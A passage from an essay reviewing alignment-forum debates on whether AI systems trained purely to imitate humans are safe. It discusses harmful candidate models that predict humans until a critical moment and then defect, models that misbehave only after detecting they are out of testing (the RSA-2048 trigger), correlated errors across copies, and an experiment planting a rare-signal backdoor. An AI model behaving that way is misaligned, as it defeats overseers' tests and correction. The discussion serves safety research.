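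Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely because the training never rewards effects on the outside world. An error need not serve any goal, and an error without a goal will not lead the AI to work around people's attempts to correct it. But the scheme works only if the human and the AI can perform the task in the same way, which they can't if, for example, the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl.

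### A wrong model that errs at the worst moment

Michael Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the cautious imitator, which asks the human when its leading models disagree. The inner alignment problem is that training can produce a model with a different objective from the one it was trained on. Commenters considered candidate models that predict the human correctly until an important moment and then choose a harmful action.

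In the uncut discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gives an example with N candidate models and N decisions. At every decision, exactly one model disagrees with all the others. Usually that model is wrong, but at one unknown decision it is the only correct one, and all the others propose the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to query the human every time. With a million equally plausible models, that would take about a million queries.

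Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule that asks less often if harmful models have little total weight. It assumes two possible actions and models that always predict a single action:

1. Add up the initial weights of the models that predict each action, leaving out models that the human's past actions have contradicted.
2. Act without asking if one action leads by more than ε, the largest total weight that harmful models could have.
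3. Also act without asking if all the remaining models predict the same action.
4. Otherwise, ask the human.

If the lead is larger than ε, harmful models cannot have decided the outcome. The imitator asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where δ is the smallest weight the correct model could have. If ε is 0.01 and δ is one in a million, that is about 10,000 questions. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, which would mean at least about 10³⁰ questions.

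Cohen expects a much smaller ratio because a harmful model has to predict the human's action and also compute when to deviate from it. The part that predicts the human's action should therefore be a simpler model by itself, and simpler models receive more weight. Christiano replies that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He also points out that if the models are a trillion bits long, the correct one could easily need 100 bits more than a harmful one. That difference is only one part in ten billion, but it would make the ratio about 2^100.

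Cohen and Christiano also disagree about when harmful models would act. Cohen expects many of them to act at the same important moments, so a single question could expose a large number at once. Christiano thinks competent ones would avoid those moments because the imitator would be most likely to ask a question then.

The imitator also has to keep the correct model among its leading ones. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, considered ten billion equally weighted models and a threshold α of 0.0001. The imitator would then keep only 10,000 models, and if it broke ties at random, the correct model would have a one in a million chance of being among them. If the correct model is left out and the kept models all turn harmful at the same moment, the imitator does not ask for help. Cohen answers that α should be set low enough to prevent this. In this example, a value below one in ten billion would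 keep every model.

A lower threshold can't help if the correct model isn't in the model class. A harmful model can then gain the most weight by predicting ordinary behavior slightly better than the harmless ones. Suppose its log loss is 0.001 nats per step lower than that of the best harmless model, but it takes 100 more bits to describe. It starts with about 10³⁰ times less weight, but the two weights are equal after about 69,000 steps. Eventually the harmless model drops out of the group of top-weighted models, and the imitator may no longer ask for help when the harmful model deviates.

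This example requires a model class that contains the harmful model but no harmless version that predicts equally well. Such a class may be unusual, because removing the harmful part of the model would often leave a harmless version. But before the critical moment, the recordings give no reason to prefer the harmless version.

Cohen and Hutter give another reason to expect neural-network training to remove the harmful part. During training, that part can only let through the output of the part that imitates people, and a constant signal would have the same effect. Training should therefore replace the harmful part with such a signal or use its parameters to improve the imitation. They acknowledge that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated if the two parts share parameters.

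### Random, fixed and situation-dependent error

The danger of an imitation error depends on when it occurs as well as how large it is. Random errors are independent of the situation and of one another. An imitator with a fixed bias makes the same error everywhere, while one with situation-dependent error behaves correctly most of the time but goes wrong under particular conditions.

Suppose a car drives along a flat road and nothing corrects or amplifies its deviations. After 10,000 steps, it is typically about 1 m off course if each step moves it 1 cm to the left or right at random, but 100 m off course if every step moves it 1 cm to the right. However, engineers can measure the constant error in any test and correct it.

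| Type of error | Over many steps | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Partly cancels out | Appears as often as in use |
| Fixed bias | Adds up | Appears in nearly every test |
| Situation-dependent | Adds up if the situation lasts or recurs | Appears only if the tests include the situation |

An AI that makes random errors can be used safely if people can undo them. A 1% failure rate is also easy to discover, since 300 independent tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A fixed bias is even easier to discover, but it can do serious damage on a long task if nobody checks the result.

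Situation-dependent error is the most serious problem for the safety case. If the relevant situation arises once in a million runs, testers need about three million randomly chosen tests for a 95% chance of including it. If the situation has never arisen before, they may not think of it.

Such an error can be very harmful even if no part of the model has a harmful goal. For example, the driving model that relies on the dashboard light fails just when the driver would start to brake. Cohen and Hutter's replies about goal-seeking subroutines don't address such errors, although an ordinary accident is very different from a takeover.

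A harder case is a model that goes wrong only when it detects that it is no longer in a test. In the *Formal Solution* discussion, the researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until it sees those factors. Testers can't create that situation without first factoring the number.

Kosoy suggested training the imitator in many artificial environments, drawn from the same distribution that the theory assumes for the real one. The imitator then couldn't tell training from use. If it had n times as much experience in training as in use, and never failed in training, its chance of failing in use would be about 1/n. Hubinger objected that a competitive system has to read real text, which would reveal the date and other signs that training is over.

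Kosoy answered that Hubinger was really objecting to the realizability assumption, which here means that we can treat the real environment as a draw from the training distribution. Hubinger agreed and doubted that the assumption would hold in practice. They first disagreed about whether results for ideal Bayesian learners apply to neural networks, but ended up agreeing that misspecification is a central problem.

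### Errors that many copies share

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an imitator, and each copy is wrong in 1% of situations. If their errors are independent, about ten copies are wrong at a time, and a majority vote is almost never wrong. If the copies share the same bias, all 1,000 are wrong in the same 1% of situations, so neither a vote nor another copy can correct the error.

The same problem affects an imitator that compares several models before acting. In the discussion of the cautious imitator, Vlad Mikulik worried that all the leading models might make correlated errors, perhaps because of how engineers approximate the ideal calculation. Cohen agreed that this could happen with neural networks and said he had solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoning. Hubinger cited evidence that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and are likely to become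 more alike as they get larger.

Kosoy suggested making the models more varied by starting their training from different random weights or adding noise during training. That could reduce errors that depend on chance, but it can't restore information that all the recordings lack, such as the tail light in the highway example.

Asking for help can also fail if many copies do it at once. Christiano raised the possibility of all the safe systems stopping to wait for instructions at the same time. If 1,000 copies each needed five minutes of a person's attention, one person would take 83 hours to answer them all. Waiting that long could be dangerous, for example if the copies were controlling vehicles.

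Dividing work into short tasks and checking each one limits how far an error can accumulate, and Conjecture's plan for specific tasks would allow this. If someone returned the car to the center of the road every 100 steps, a bias of 1 cm per step would never take it more than 1 m off course. Short tasks without checks would not help, because the same bias could affect every task. The checker must also be able to recognize the error, and another copy of the model with the same bias may not be.

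### What the disagreement depends on

Cohen and Hutter defend systems trained only to imitate people. They consider long-term planning agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, far more dangerous, and they want regulators to treat imitators separately. But developers also train leading language models by reinforcement learning, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so the argument for pure imitation doesn't cover those models. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* also treats reinforcement learning as the risky step, because the model can learn to exploit flaws in the system that rates its answers.

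The safety case therefore depends partly on whether pure imitation is useful enough that developers don't go beyond it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that imitating safe people has safety benefits but says there is no reason to expect an imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. It proposes having a predictive model predict what people would write under other conditions, such as a world with more capable researchers. Even then, the model would be limited to what some conceivable human could do.

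A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) argues that imitation has another limit, because language models have nothing comparable to the open-ended way people keep learning over long periods, alone and together. If so, imitators may be unable to do long research projects, and developers will have a strong reason to add other kinds of training. Evidence that pure imitators can complete such projects in short, checked steps would weaken this objection.

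Experiments could also help settle whether training removes harmful parts of an imitator. Researchers could train an imitator to misbehave in response to a rare signal, then continue training it on human recordings that never contain the signal. If Cohen and Hutter are right that training repurposes unused parts, the misbehavior should fade. If it persisted, especially in larger networks, that would support Hubinger's concern. The evidence would be indirect, because a planted response is much simpler than a subroutine that plans.

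Researchers could study shared errors by training imitators with different architectures, sensors and recordings, then comparing their mistakes in rare situations. If the imitators seldom made the same mistake, their disagreement would be a useful signal to stop and ask, but if they often did, comparing even many of them would give little protection.

The dispute between Cohen and Christiano about the relative weight of harmful and correct models is harder to settle by experiment, because it depends on the length of the shortest program of each kind, which no algorithm can compute in general.
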